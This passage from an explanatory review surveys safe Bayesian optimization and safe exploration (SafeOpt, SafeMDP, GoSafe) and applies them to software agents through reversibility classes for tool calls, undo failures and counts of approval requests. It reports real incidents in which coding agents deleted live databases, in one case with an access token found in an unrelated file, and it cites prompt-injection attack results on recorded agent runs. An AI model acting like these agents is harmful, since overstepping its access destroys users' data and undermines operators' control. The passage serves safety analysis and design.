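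Two of the three versions learned directly from the safe and unsafe results. The third also used a simulation of the beamline to estimate the missing quantity, the distance between the beam and the narrowest part of its path. It fitted a GP to the observed results combined with the simulated distances, and had about 80% fewer violations than the other two.

The result therefore supports the claim that a graded estimate of danger is very useful even if it comes from a simulation, but it provides little evidence about how much safer safe BO is than ordinary tuning. The benefit depends on the simulation's accuracy, and the researchers tested how far the simulation could deviate from the true constraint before the method stopped being worthwhile. In their tests the "real" beamline was itself a computer model, so the actual deviation at the facility remained unknown.

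Stricker and colleagues propose a method that leaves the final choice of trials to a person. Their example is a simulated 14-day culture of hamster cells that produces a drug protein. The recipe has eight inputs, including temperature, acidity and nutrient amounts. The aim is to produce as much protein as possible while keeping its purity above 80%.

After 10 initial experiments, a GP predicts the results of new recipes. The program then displays the recipes that offer the best trade-offs between four quantities: the predicted yield, its uncertainty, the probability of sufficient purity, and how well the yield withstands small errors in carrying out the recipe. The expert sets minimum values and picks a batch to run.

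In the worked example, the expert at first accepts any recipe with at least a 60% chance of being pure enough. Even if the model is right, the expert could expect up to two of the five recipes in a batch to fail. After six rounds the expert raises the requirement to 90%, and only three recipes are left to run. This is constrained BO with human judgement added, not safe BO. The approach makes sense because an impure batch wastes two weeks of reactor time but doesn't damage the reactor.

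Stricker and colleagues tested performance in simulation, without a real expert. They compared four ways of choosing among candidate recipes, with five random starts each and 30 iterations. The best was a simulated "expert" who always picked the candidate with the best true result, which no person could know. Choosing the highest predicted yield came second, and choosing the most uncertain recipe did badly. The test shows how much good choices could help, but not whether people make them. Stricker and colleagues also warn that a human can introduce bias.

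### Laboratories, where most failures waste a run

Automated laboratories combine an optimizer with robots that carry out and measure experiments. Their "constraints" include both known and unknown ones.

*Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) deals with constraints that are known before the experiments begin. For instance, a reaction shouldn't be hotter than the boiling point of its solvent, which is 100 °C for water but only 66 °C for tetrahydrofuran. Most optimizers apply one temperature range to every solvent, so they might propose tetrahydrofuran at 100 °C. The total volume of two liquids also can't exceed that of their container, and some combinations of chemicals are dangerous.

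Hickman and colleagues' optimizer, Gryffin, lets a chemist write a short function that labels any proposed experiment as feasible or infeasible. The function can be as irregular as the chemist likes. Gryffin then searches only the feasible experiments for the most useful one to run next. Hickman and colleagues tested this approach on mathematical functions and two simulated chemistry problems.

Such a rule protects better than any confidence bound if it is correct and complete. It requires no safe seed or smoothness assumption, and it blocks the same experiments from the first day onward. However, it covers only dangers that someone anticipated.

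One unknown constraint is whether a new molecule can be made. Hickman and colleagues left this case to later work, and members of the group then developed Anubis, which uses failed experiments to learn what conditions are feasible.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, list the typical failures in materials research: a recipe doesn't produce the intended crystal phase, a thin film peels off, a device short-circuits, or the automated analysis returns no number. The list also includes "unsafe operation", but most of the other failures waste a sample and some machine time. For these failures, they recommend constrained Bayesian optimization and methods that learn from failed runs.

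Allowing failed experiments is reasonable when the failure is a peeled film, since crossing a region of failures to reach a new material uses up only a few samples. But the word "constraint" also covers failures with much worse consequences. An optimizer that learns from failed syntheses treats an explosion as one more failed synthesis, unless a chemist has excluded it with a rule or given it a separate limit. A low failure rate in an automated laboratory is therefore evidence of efficiency, but little evidence of how well the optimizer would avoid a dangerous experiment.

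### What the successful runs had in common

In the successful hardware runs, safe BO started from a setting that people already knew to work and improved it. HIPA had operators and a history of normal settings, and the quadrotor had a stable controller.

The engineers' choices also accounted for much of the constraint's smoothness. They tuned a few settings within ranges they had chosen. At HIPA, each magnet current could change by at most 2 amperes in either direction, a typical range for manual tuning. In the full-current run, merging 224 signals into one may have been enough to make the GP's bounds invalid, which suggests how easily such choices can make the constraint less smooth.

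A drone rotates faster before it crashes, and losses at HIPA rise before the beam damages a component, so measuring these quantities gave a warning before anything broke. When Berkenkamp and colleagues measured only the distance from the target, they had no such warning and the drone crashed. The isotope study had to obtain its warning signal from a simulation.

Trials were also repeatable. The drone flew the same manoeuvre each time, and the accelerator's feedback systems brought the beam back to a steady state before the next measurement. Laboratory trials are harder to repeat. Wakabayashi and Otsuka mention equipment that drifts over a campaign, so the same recipe can give a different result a month later.

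Safety at HIPA did not depend on the optimizer alone, because the accelerator also had an interlock. The interlock reacts to the actual signal and needs no prediction, so it still works if the kernel is wrong. It protected the accelerator from CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead just as it did from safe BO. Safe BO caused fewer interruptions, and when its model failed at full current, the result was a stopped beam. No such protection is described for the quadrotor runs, one of which ended in a crash.

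This kind of protection is possible because an accelerator's loss signals rise before damage occurs, early enough for the interlock to stop the beam. A step limit or a 10% buffer would not have the same effect on a machine whose first sign of trouble is damage.

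## Trials that cannot be reset and actions that cannot be undone

An engineer testing a controller returns the machine to the same starting condition between trials, so one trial does not affect how the next one starts.

Standard safe BO relies on this reset. SafeOpt can try settings at opposite ends of its safe set in consecutive rounds, because every certified setting is available in every round and its safety margin doesn't depend on earlier trials. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call this a bandit setting, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, because the player can pull any arm at any time.

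Without a reset, each action also determines the state in which the agent takes the next one. Deleting an old copy of a file is harmless only after the agent has saved a new one, so the safety margin depends on the state as well as the action. An action can also lead to a state that the agent can't leave. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state.

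### Safety as the ability to return

Many algorithms that explore an MDP favour states they have rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that every state can be reached from every other, a property called ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) argues that most physical systems don't have this property. For example, a helicopter can't fly home after a crash, and a careful skier avoids a valley that has no lift back up.

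They define safety as the ability to return. The learner starts in a home state and explores until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time T. It then switches from its exploration policy to a return policy. Exploration is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

E[ P(the return policy reaches home from S_T) ] ≥ p,

where S_T is the state at the time of the recall. The average E covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about its environment. At a level of 0.95, a helicopter that is learning to fly could land safely with a probability of at least 95% when the experiment ends.

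A single return policy has to work in every environment the learner considers possible. Suppose two maps are equally likely. On one, the left path from a clearing leads home and the right path ends at a cliff; on the other, the paths are reversed. The learner knows that there is a way back from the clearing, but it has only a 50% chance of choosing it. Moldovan and Abbeel use an example of this kind to show that the existence of a way back does not ensure that the learner will return.

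Averaging the possible environments into one is also a mistake. For example, an undo command might either always work or never work, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt works independently with a probability of 50%, so at least one of ten attempts appears to succeed 99.9% of the time. In reality the attempts all succeed or all fail, so the chance of undoing the action is 50% no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

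Deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They plan with the averaged model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty about where each action leads. In the undo example, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt. If v is the estimated chance of getting home, then

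v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v,

because an attempt incurs the penalty, leads home half the time and otherwise changes nothing. The solution is v = 0. The true chance is 50%, so the estimate errs on the side of caution, and the algorithm would not rely on this command at all. The price is that it may also refuse to explore places from which it could have returned.

### A harmless square with no way out

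Turchetta and colleagues brought the ability to return into safe BO with an algorithm called SafeMDP. It may visit a state only if the state meets three conditions:

- **Safe:** the confidence bounds certify that the state's safety value is at or above the threshold.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads there from a state that the algorithm may already visit.
- **Returnable:** a path leads from there back to those states and passes only through certified ones.

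Their test case was a rover on Mars that moves between squares one metre wide. It can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25 degrees to be cautious, which is a rise of about 0.47 metres per square. Driving downhill counts as safe. Here is a made-up patch of ground with the height of each square:

| A: 0 m (start) | B: 0 m | C: 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| **D: −0.4 m** | **E: −0.8 m** | **F: −2.0 m** |

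The rover can stand safely on all six squares. It can't get to C, because the climb from B is 1 metre. It can drop from B to E, and although it can't climb straight back, it can return through D and A in two climbs of 0.4 metres. It can also drop from E to F, but then it is stuck, because the climb back to E is 1.2 metres and the climb to C is 3 metres.

A rover that checks only the slope of its next move could drive into F without exceeding the limit, but it could never get out. SafeMDP never enters F, and it enters E only after certifying that both climbs on the way back are within the limit.

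The rover doesn't know the heights in advance. A GP predicts them from the squares the rover has measured, and SafeMDP then works much like SafeOpt. It picks the most uncertain permitted square that might enlarge the safe set and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the way is safe, and the algorithm eventually explores everything the rover can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee relies on SafeOpt's assumptions and also requires every action to have a known, deterministic outcome.

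Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a real terrain model of a 120-by-70-metre area. The area had a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. Another version kept the return condition but ignored the slope limit, so it treated every square as returnable. It crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. As in the quadrotor experiments, the researchers used a fixed confidence parameter instead of the one in the theorem, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to SafeMDP's result here.

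The rover is uncertain only about the slope. It knows which square each move leads to, an advantage that software agents often lack. An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead can't safely learn which ones are irreversible by trying them, a difficulty known as the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

### Interrupting a trial that goes wrong

Requiring an algorithm to be able to return limits where it can go. It can explore further with a backup policy, a controller known to be safe that takes over when a trial goes wrong. SafeOpt classifies a whole trial as safe or unsafe, but a robot takes time to reach a dangerous state. *GoSafe* monitors the robot during the trial and switches to the backup policy if the robot gets close to one. It can therefore try controllers that SafeOpt would never certify as safe, such as those beyond the unsafe gap between 5.2 and 7 in the earlier example.

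The algorithm has three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until there is nothing left to gain.
2. It tries safe controllers from other starting states. This shows from which states it can still rescue the machine, and with which controller.
3. It tries controllers that it can't certify. If the machine comes to the border of the region from which a rescue is possible, the backup policy takes over.

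If an uncertified controller completes its trial without a rescue, the algorithm adds it to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore the settings around it. A rescue doesn't prove that the controller would have failed, so the algorithm may try it again after learning to rescue the machine from more states.

The safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's and depends on similar assumptions, including a safe seed and a known bound on the RKHS norm. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller keeps the machine inside the region where the backup can still rescue it. A controller that lets the machine swing far out before it settles would trigger the backup every time.

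In a test on a Furuta pendulum, the algorithm had two gains to tune. It spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second. Most trials in the third stage ended early, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best in the first region. The pendulum never fell in the algorithm's runs. In two runs, constrained BO found similar controllers after only 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. It used a lengthscale ten times longer to explore faster, which may have added to the failures.

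The second stage is practical only for machines whose state consists of very few numbers. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed this stage. Its algorithm records every state the machine passes through during a safe trial. Because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller, a controller that once passed safely through a state can serve as the backup for that state.

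During an uncertified trial, the algorithm keeps comparing the machine's state with the recorded ones. The trial may continue as long as at least one recorded state satisfies

l ≥ L · (d + m).

Here l is the lower bound on the safety margin of the controller recorded with that state, d is the distance between that state and the current one, m is the furthest the machine can move between two measurements, and L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance between states. Suppose a controller keeps a robot arm at least 30 centimetres from a wall, L is 1, and the arm moves at most 5 centimetres between measurements. The trial may continue while the arm is within 25 centimetres of a state recorded with that controller.

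Sukhija and colleagues tuned three parameters of a real robot arm that had to follow a path past a wall. They ran three searches of 50 trials each, and no trial broke the safety limit. If each trial independently had a 2% chance of breaking it, all 150 would be safe only about 5% of the time. The controller that the algorithm found was more aggressive than the manufacturer's and followed the path more accurately. It was also better than the controller that a version of SafeOpt found.

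In one simulated task, with 20 runs of 200 trials each, 99.9% of the trials were safe, so about four of the 4,000 were unsafe. These failures happened in the part of the algorithm that works like SafeOpt, not in the trials with a backup.

The guarantee depends on m, which Sukhija and colleagues admit can be hard to estimate. For a software agent, there may be no useful value of m. A robot arm has to cross the space between its path and the wall before it hits the wall, but a command that deletes a database can take the system directly from a safe state to a harmful one, with no intermediate state for a monitor to detect.

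The proof also does not cover limits on a total that builds up over a trial, such as a cap on an agent's spending. A backup policy can be safe from the moment it takes over and still push the total over the limit. Both algorithms also still need the reset. GoSafeOpt starts every trial from the same known state, and GoSafe must be able to start trials from other states it chooses.

### Classes of tool calls

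A software agent's context, the text it works from, is the only part of it that an operator can always reset. Resetting the context does not undo changes the agent has made elsewhere, and it can add to the harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then makes a mistake, and the operator cuts the context back to a point before the payment. The money is still gone, but the agent has no record of sending it and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent may retry after a rollback.

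Their own system sorts each tool call into one of five classes before the agent makes it. A classifier looks up the tool in a registry, and a gate then applies the policy for that class. The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools | Example |
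|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Act | 333 | Reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | The actor restores the exact earlier state alone | Act, then notify | 31 | Committing a change in Git, a version-control program |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 | Creating a database table |
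| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can reverse the effect or make up for it | Never act autonomously | 115 | Running a command that writes to a database |

The middle class, R2, covers actions that the agent can make up for but not exactly reverse. In the database program SQLite, for example, creating a certain type of table and then deleting it leaves behind an empty internal table, which is usually acceptable. A payment doesn't belong in R2 just because a refund command exists, since the payment may have had other consequences that a refund doesn't undo.

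A call's class can depend on its arguments, and a call with several effects takes the class of the most serious one. A tool that isn't in the registry counts as R4 unless a trusted description of it suggests otherwise. Operators can lower a call's class if they save the state beforehand and have a way to restore it, but this doesn't work for disclosures, such as sent emails.

Another system, POLAR, does not use fixed labels. It looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one and rejects the call if its reversibility falls below a threshold. Waghmare and Sufi did not test the two approaches against each other.

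The registry's labels are drafts, written and checked with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Of these 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, so it over-represents the classes that are hardest to judge. If the match rate within each class held for the whole registry, about 74% of the labels would match. The review confirmed only one of the 31 R1 labels and put the other 30 tools in a higher class. This disagreement is the most worrying, because an agent can use R1 tools to change something without asking first.

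Many of the differences came from assumptions about the setting, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change or who would carry out the recovery. The reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions before deciding, so the review does not establish which labels are right. But it shows that someone who knows the definitions well can still disagree with the registry on about half of such a sample.

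MCP already lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only or destructive, among other things. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them. The makers' labels would have let the agent use 20 tools without asking where the registry required approval, and would have required approval for 41 tools that the registry let it use without asking. The labels also can't mark an action as compensable.

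### When an undo erases someone else's work

Even when an undo command exists, using it may do damage. In one set of experiments, researchers saved a copy of a file before an agent edited it. In some tests another person then edited the file too, and the researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's change.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is otherwise unchanged | Merge the versions |
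|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four test files. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original, so a test that compared the file only with its earlier version would have shown complete success.

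The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both the table and the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

Git's standard undo command removes the latest commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. The command also failed to restore the full earlier state when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions. These failures contradict the registry's unconditional R1 label for commits.

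The Mars rover in SafeMDP operates alone, so a path back to a known state is enough. On a shared system, other people keep working after the agent acts, so restoring the earlier state can itself be harmful. The agent has to reverse its own change without undoing other people's, and sometimes the only safe course is to stop and leave the decision to a person.

Whether an undo works can also depend on details outside the action. The tool call that closes a browser tab is the same for every browser and type of text field, but whether restoring the tab recovers typed text can depend on both. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Text in a plain input box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

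### How often the agent would have to ask

A gate that requires approval for every action protects well but gives people a great deal to approve. To measure this trade-off, Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often each policy would have required approval. In 949 of these runs, the data that the agent read contained instructions hidden by an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those 47.

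| Policy | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| Same, with saved copies of files | 1,903 | 29 |

The session guard is an extra rule under which any call that could send data to an unapproved destination counts as R4 once the agent has read data. This includes opening a web page, because the address can carry stolen information. All 11 additional catches came from this treatment of web pages. Without it, the classes caught 18 actions, as many as the simple rule of asking before every write.

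The classes, which separate harmless changes from irreversible ones, therefore did not reduce the number of interruptions. Both policies required approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run, and exactly equally often in the airline, retail and telecom customer service runs. Saving copies of files beforehand exempted 15 calls from approval, but only one of them was in an ordinary run, and the other 14 were in runs with an attacker's instructions.

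The counts come from recordings, so nobody answered the approval requests and no agent changed its actions after a refusal. They show how much a person would have had to approve, but not whether that person would have noticed the attacks. The attack results also come from only a few cases, selected because the harmful action could be identified.

### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second deletion described near the beginning happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote while the data was still missing.

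The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume contained the live database. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

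When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. If this explanation is accurate, the agent was wrong about where its action would lead, whereas SafeMDP's theorem assumes that an agent knows this.

The backups appeared to be gone too. Railway's *Backups* explains that customers can schedule daily, weekly and monthly copies, but Crane quotes another line from the company's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion,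 Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deletion could be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data, and reports that the restoration was apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data back. He says the deletion only made the scheduled backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters. He doesn't specify which copy the data was restored from.

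The data was back after about three days, but the deletion still fails two of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state existed, but PocketOS could not write it back without Railway's help. By then the rental firms had already spent a weekend working without their bookings, and the recovery did not undo the hours they had lost. Neither account describes how PocketOS combined the recovered database with any bookings made in the meantime. In the experiments, restoring a saved copy in that situation erased later work.

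Not every customer could count on such a rescue. In a later post on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same help after a command wiped the contents of a live database. The reply described the two cases as "very different scenarios". The PocketOS agent had deleted a volume through Railway's interface, whereas this customer had run a command inside the database.

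At the time of the incident, whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how the request reached Railway. A person who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent sent the same request through the API, where the deletion took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups. A backup policy needs time between the action and the harm for someone to step in, and the delay provides it. The delay made the call more reversible without changing its name or arguments, which are all a classifier can use unless the operator adds information about the deployment.

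## Whether an agent can start from actions known to be safe

SafeOpt assumes, without checking, that its seed actions are safe, and every later safety certificate depends on that assumption. If the user is wrong about the seed, the first trial may cause harm even if the kernel is good.

The quadrotor's seed, a pair of gains with which the drone flew badly but stably, shows what a seed needs. The engineers knew before the search began that these gains were safe for that drone and manoeuvre. Repeating the flight did not make it more dangerous, which matters because SafeOpt may run the same choice many times to narrow its interval. The seed was also close enough to better gains that SafeOpt could use results at the seed to certify some of them as safe.

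Without that closeness, a safe initial set can be useless. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning mobile networks, warns that with a poor initial set and cautious settings, the algorithm may never explore beyond that set, so the best option it finds is one it started with.

An agent's first actions have to meet the same requirements, in surroundings that change far more than a drone laboratory does.

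### When the safe choices change

Contextual safe BO treats an outside condition, such as the weather, as an extra input to the GP. Berkenkamp and colleagues multiply two kernels, one for the settings and one for the context, so an earlier result provides much information only if both its settings and its context are similar to the current ones. For the quadrotor, the context was flight speed, with a lengthscale of 0.25 metres per second. The context factor is 0.85 between speeds of 1 and 1.1 metres per second, but only 0.03 between 1 and 1.8. Flights at the lowest speed therefore provide almost no information about the highest, so the algorithm had to move up through the speeds in between.

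The algorithm recalculates the safe set for the current context before each trial. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (2019), the safe set of heating controller settings began as a small region around the existing ones. It later grew to include the best setting and changed with the context at the end of the heating season.

This approach requires the algorithm to know the context before the trial starts. Stenger and colleagues add that a single constant value must describe the context well enough for the whole trial. The guarantee also needs a certified choice in every context, and in practice there may not be one. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (2023) found that a large β or noisy measurements could leave contextual SafeOpt with an empty safe set. When that happened, the researchers had it take the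 action with the smallest estimated violation, which keeps the system running but gives up the guarantee.

If conditions drift over time, the same context never returns and old results become less reliable. Stenger and colleagues describe two remedies. One adds time to the kernel, so that a result loses influence as it ages. The other deletes old data, either all at once or as it passes a certain age. After a complete reset, the algorithm needs a seed again, and the original one may no longer be safe.

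Standard SafeOpt can't respond to drift because its lower bounds never fall. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, changed this in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. The user has to supply M, the most that any safety margin can change in one time step. TVSafeOpt allows for a drop of M in every old lower bound at each step. With a threshold of 0, it certifies a choice x′ only if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

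l(x) − L·d(x, x′) − M ≥ 0.

Suppose the lower bound at the seed is 1.5 and M is 0.1. If no new result raises the bound, it falls to 0.5 after 10 steps, and the seed's certificate lasts 14 steps. If M is 0.5, the certificate lasts two steps. If a margin of 1.5 can vanish in one step, M is at least 1.5, and the algorithm cannot certify anything beyond the seed.

In a made-up test problem by Li and colleagues, the seed's true safety margin falls from 0.91 to −0.18 by step 30. TVSafeOpt dropped the seed in time, while SafeOpt kept treating it as safe. In a simulated gas compressor station with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe set contained 73.9% fewer unsafe choices than SafeOpt's, but it covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret was 74.9% higher than SafeOpt's. TVSafeOpt stops when no choice qualifies as safe, which helps only if stopping is safe.

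*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) extends SafeMDP, the algorithm for the Mars rover, to settings where safety changes over time. Near the Moon's poles, the light that a rover needs for power changes drastically over time, so the rover needs a route back to a place that will still be safe when it arrives. The method needs limits on how fast safety changes over distance and time. The paper explicitly excludes hazards that are either present or absent, such as cliffs, and hazards that appear suddenly between two steps.

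Those exclusions matter for software because a database address leads to either a test copy or live data, with nothing in between, and one edit to a configuration file can switch between them.

### One command, two databases

In late July 2026, a coding agent erased a website's live database with a command meant for disposable databases. The details come from the developer's account on Reddit. The best source for the mechanism is Madden (2026), *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, because it comes from Prisma, which makes the database tool involved, though it also uses the incident to promote a new version of the tool.

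Prisma changes a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. To plan a migration, older versions replay the whole migration history in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Hosting services often don't let Prisma create a shadow database, so the developer has to supply the address of one.

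The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), whose title quotes the agent's message "The database is destroyed. I am to blame", lists user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools among the losses. The database belonged to a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

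The same command would have been harmless if the shadow database had been a real scratch database. In contextual safe BO terms, the command was in the safe set for one context but not the other, and a single argument determined the context. Recalculating the safe set for each context can't prevent this mistake if the algorithm has the wrong context.

People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a customer of the hosting company Railway, reports typing the live database's address into the same field and losing every table. An agent may also never choose the context. In *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, an account of its own loss, the company Wisp traces the cause to a settings file in the folder where the agent was working. The agent picked up the live database's address from that file without looking for it.

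Madden's solution checks the context when a migration runs. In Prisma 8, every database carries a marker that records the version of its structure, and a migration won't run unless the marker matches the version it starts from. Prisma 8 also has no shadow database. The marker check would stop many migrations sent to the wrong address, but it can't distinguish a test copy from a live database with the same structure.

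### Candidates for an agent's seed

Read-only calls are the obvious place to start. They change nothing, so the agent can usually repeat them. But they can still expose data, because a later call can pass on what the agent has read. What it reads may also contain an attacker's instructions or a credential, like the access token that the PocketOS agent used.

A command's name is also poor evidence that the command only reads data. `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a comparison, but it emptied a database. The seed is much more reliable if the agent's account has no write permission, because the database then rejects destructive commands whatever their names. Antipov recommends read-only access by default. To prevent leaks, the operator also has to limit which data the agent can read and where it can send data.

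**Actions in a sandbox**, an isolated copy of the system, also let the agent practise changes. They are safe as long as the copy is separate from the live system, which the PocketOS test environment was not. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's real home directory for a temporary backup. A sandbox therefore needs its own credentials and no connection to the live system, not just an instruction telling the agent to stay inside it.

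Madden describes a planned service that copies the live database, applies a migration to the copy and reports the result. The test shows whether the commands work on the data at the time of the copy, so Madden goes too far in writing that it tells the developer "with certainty" whether the migration is safe to deploy. Customers may add records before the real migration runs, and other programs that rely on the old structure may not be connected to the copy.

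If a person has approved an action before, there is evidence from outside the algorithm that it is safe, as there should be for a seed. But the person approved a particular call in a particular state. Deleting a folder of temporary files may be fine one day and destroy a colleague's work the next. Paying an approved invoice a second time is an error even though the call is identical.

The scope of an approval also matters. Older Prisma versions have an option called `--accept-data-loss`, which approves the loss of any data the command destroys. The equivalent option in Prisma 8 covers only the operations listed in the current plan, such as dropping one named column. Prisma 8 also checks the database before and after each migration step, and skips any step whose result is already in place. For actions that write data, an approval tied to exact arguments, with checks like these at execution,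 comes closest to a known-safe starting action that an agent can repeat.

Many safety methods fall back on doing nothing, which is safe only if the system can be left in its current state. Suppose an agent runs a migration that renames the column storing delivery addresses, and its next task is to update the shop's software to use the new name. The migration is harmless as part of the full plan, but if the agent stops there, every new order fails until someone updates the software.

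Stopping is a valid seed before the work begins and at any later point where the system works as it is. Operators can create more such points, for example by keeping the old and new column names working until the software has switched over, or by using a migration tool that cancels the entire change if one part fails. An agent can't assume that stopping is safe unless it can tell whether it has reached such a point.

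### What a clean test record proves

An operator might try to certify a seed by running it many times. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time at five minutes per run |
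|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 29 years |

Completing 3,000 runs without a failure supports only an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. To get through 10,000 actions with a 1% risk of any failure, an agent needs a rate of about one in a million, and showing that takes about 3 million clean runs. Running tests in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number needed. A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs more than 4,700 runs in total to get back to 0.1%.

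These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. Running one prompt 3,000 times on one test database gives an upper limit on the failure rate for that prompt and database. The rate can be different with other users, other data or a new version of the model, and the earlier runs don't give a limit for those cases.

The tests must themselves be safe, because a rare failure on the live system does real damage. The operator therefore needs a sandbox again. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a test of protections against deletion deleted the real files.

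### Searching for rare failures

The 3/n rule uses only the results of the runs. A tester with access to the model can learn more, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a harmful course of action has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the model, the tester can instead steer a search towards that course of action and compute its probability from the probabilities of its tokens.

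Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, apply this idea in a system called BOA. It searches the agent's possible trajectories, meaning sequences of model output and tool results. The user sets a likelihood budget ε, and BOA considers a trajectory only if it is at least ε times as likely as a typical one of the same length. The safety score is

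S = (total probability of the safe trajectories within the budget) / (total probability of all trajectories within the budget).

BOA can't examine every trajectory, so it estimates the score as follows:

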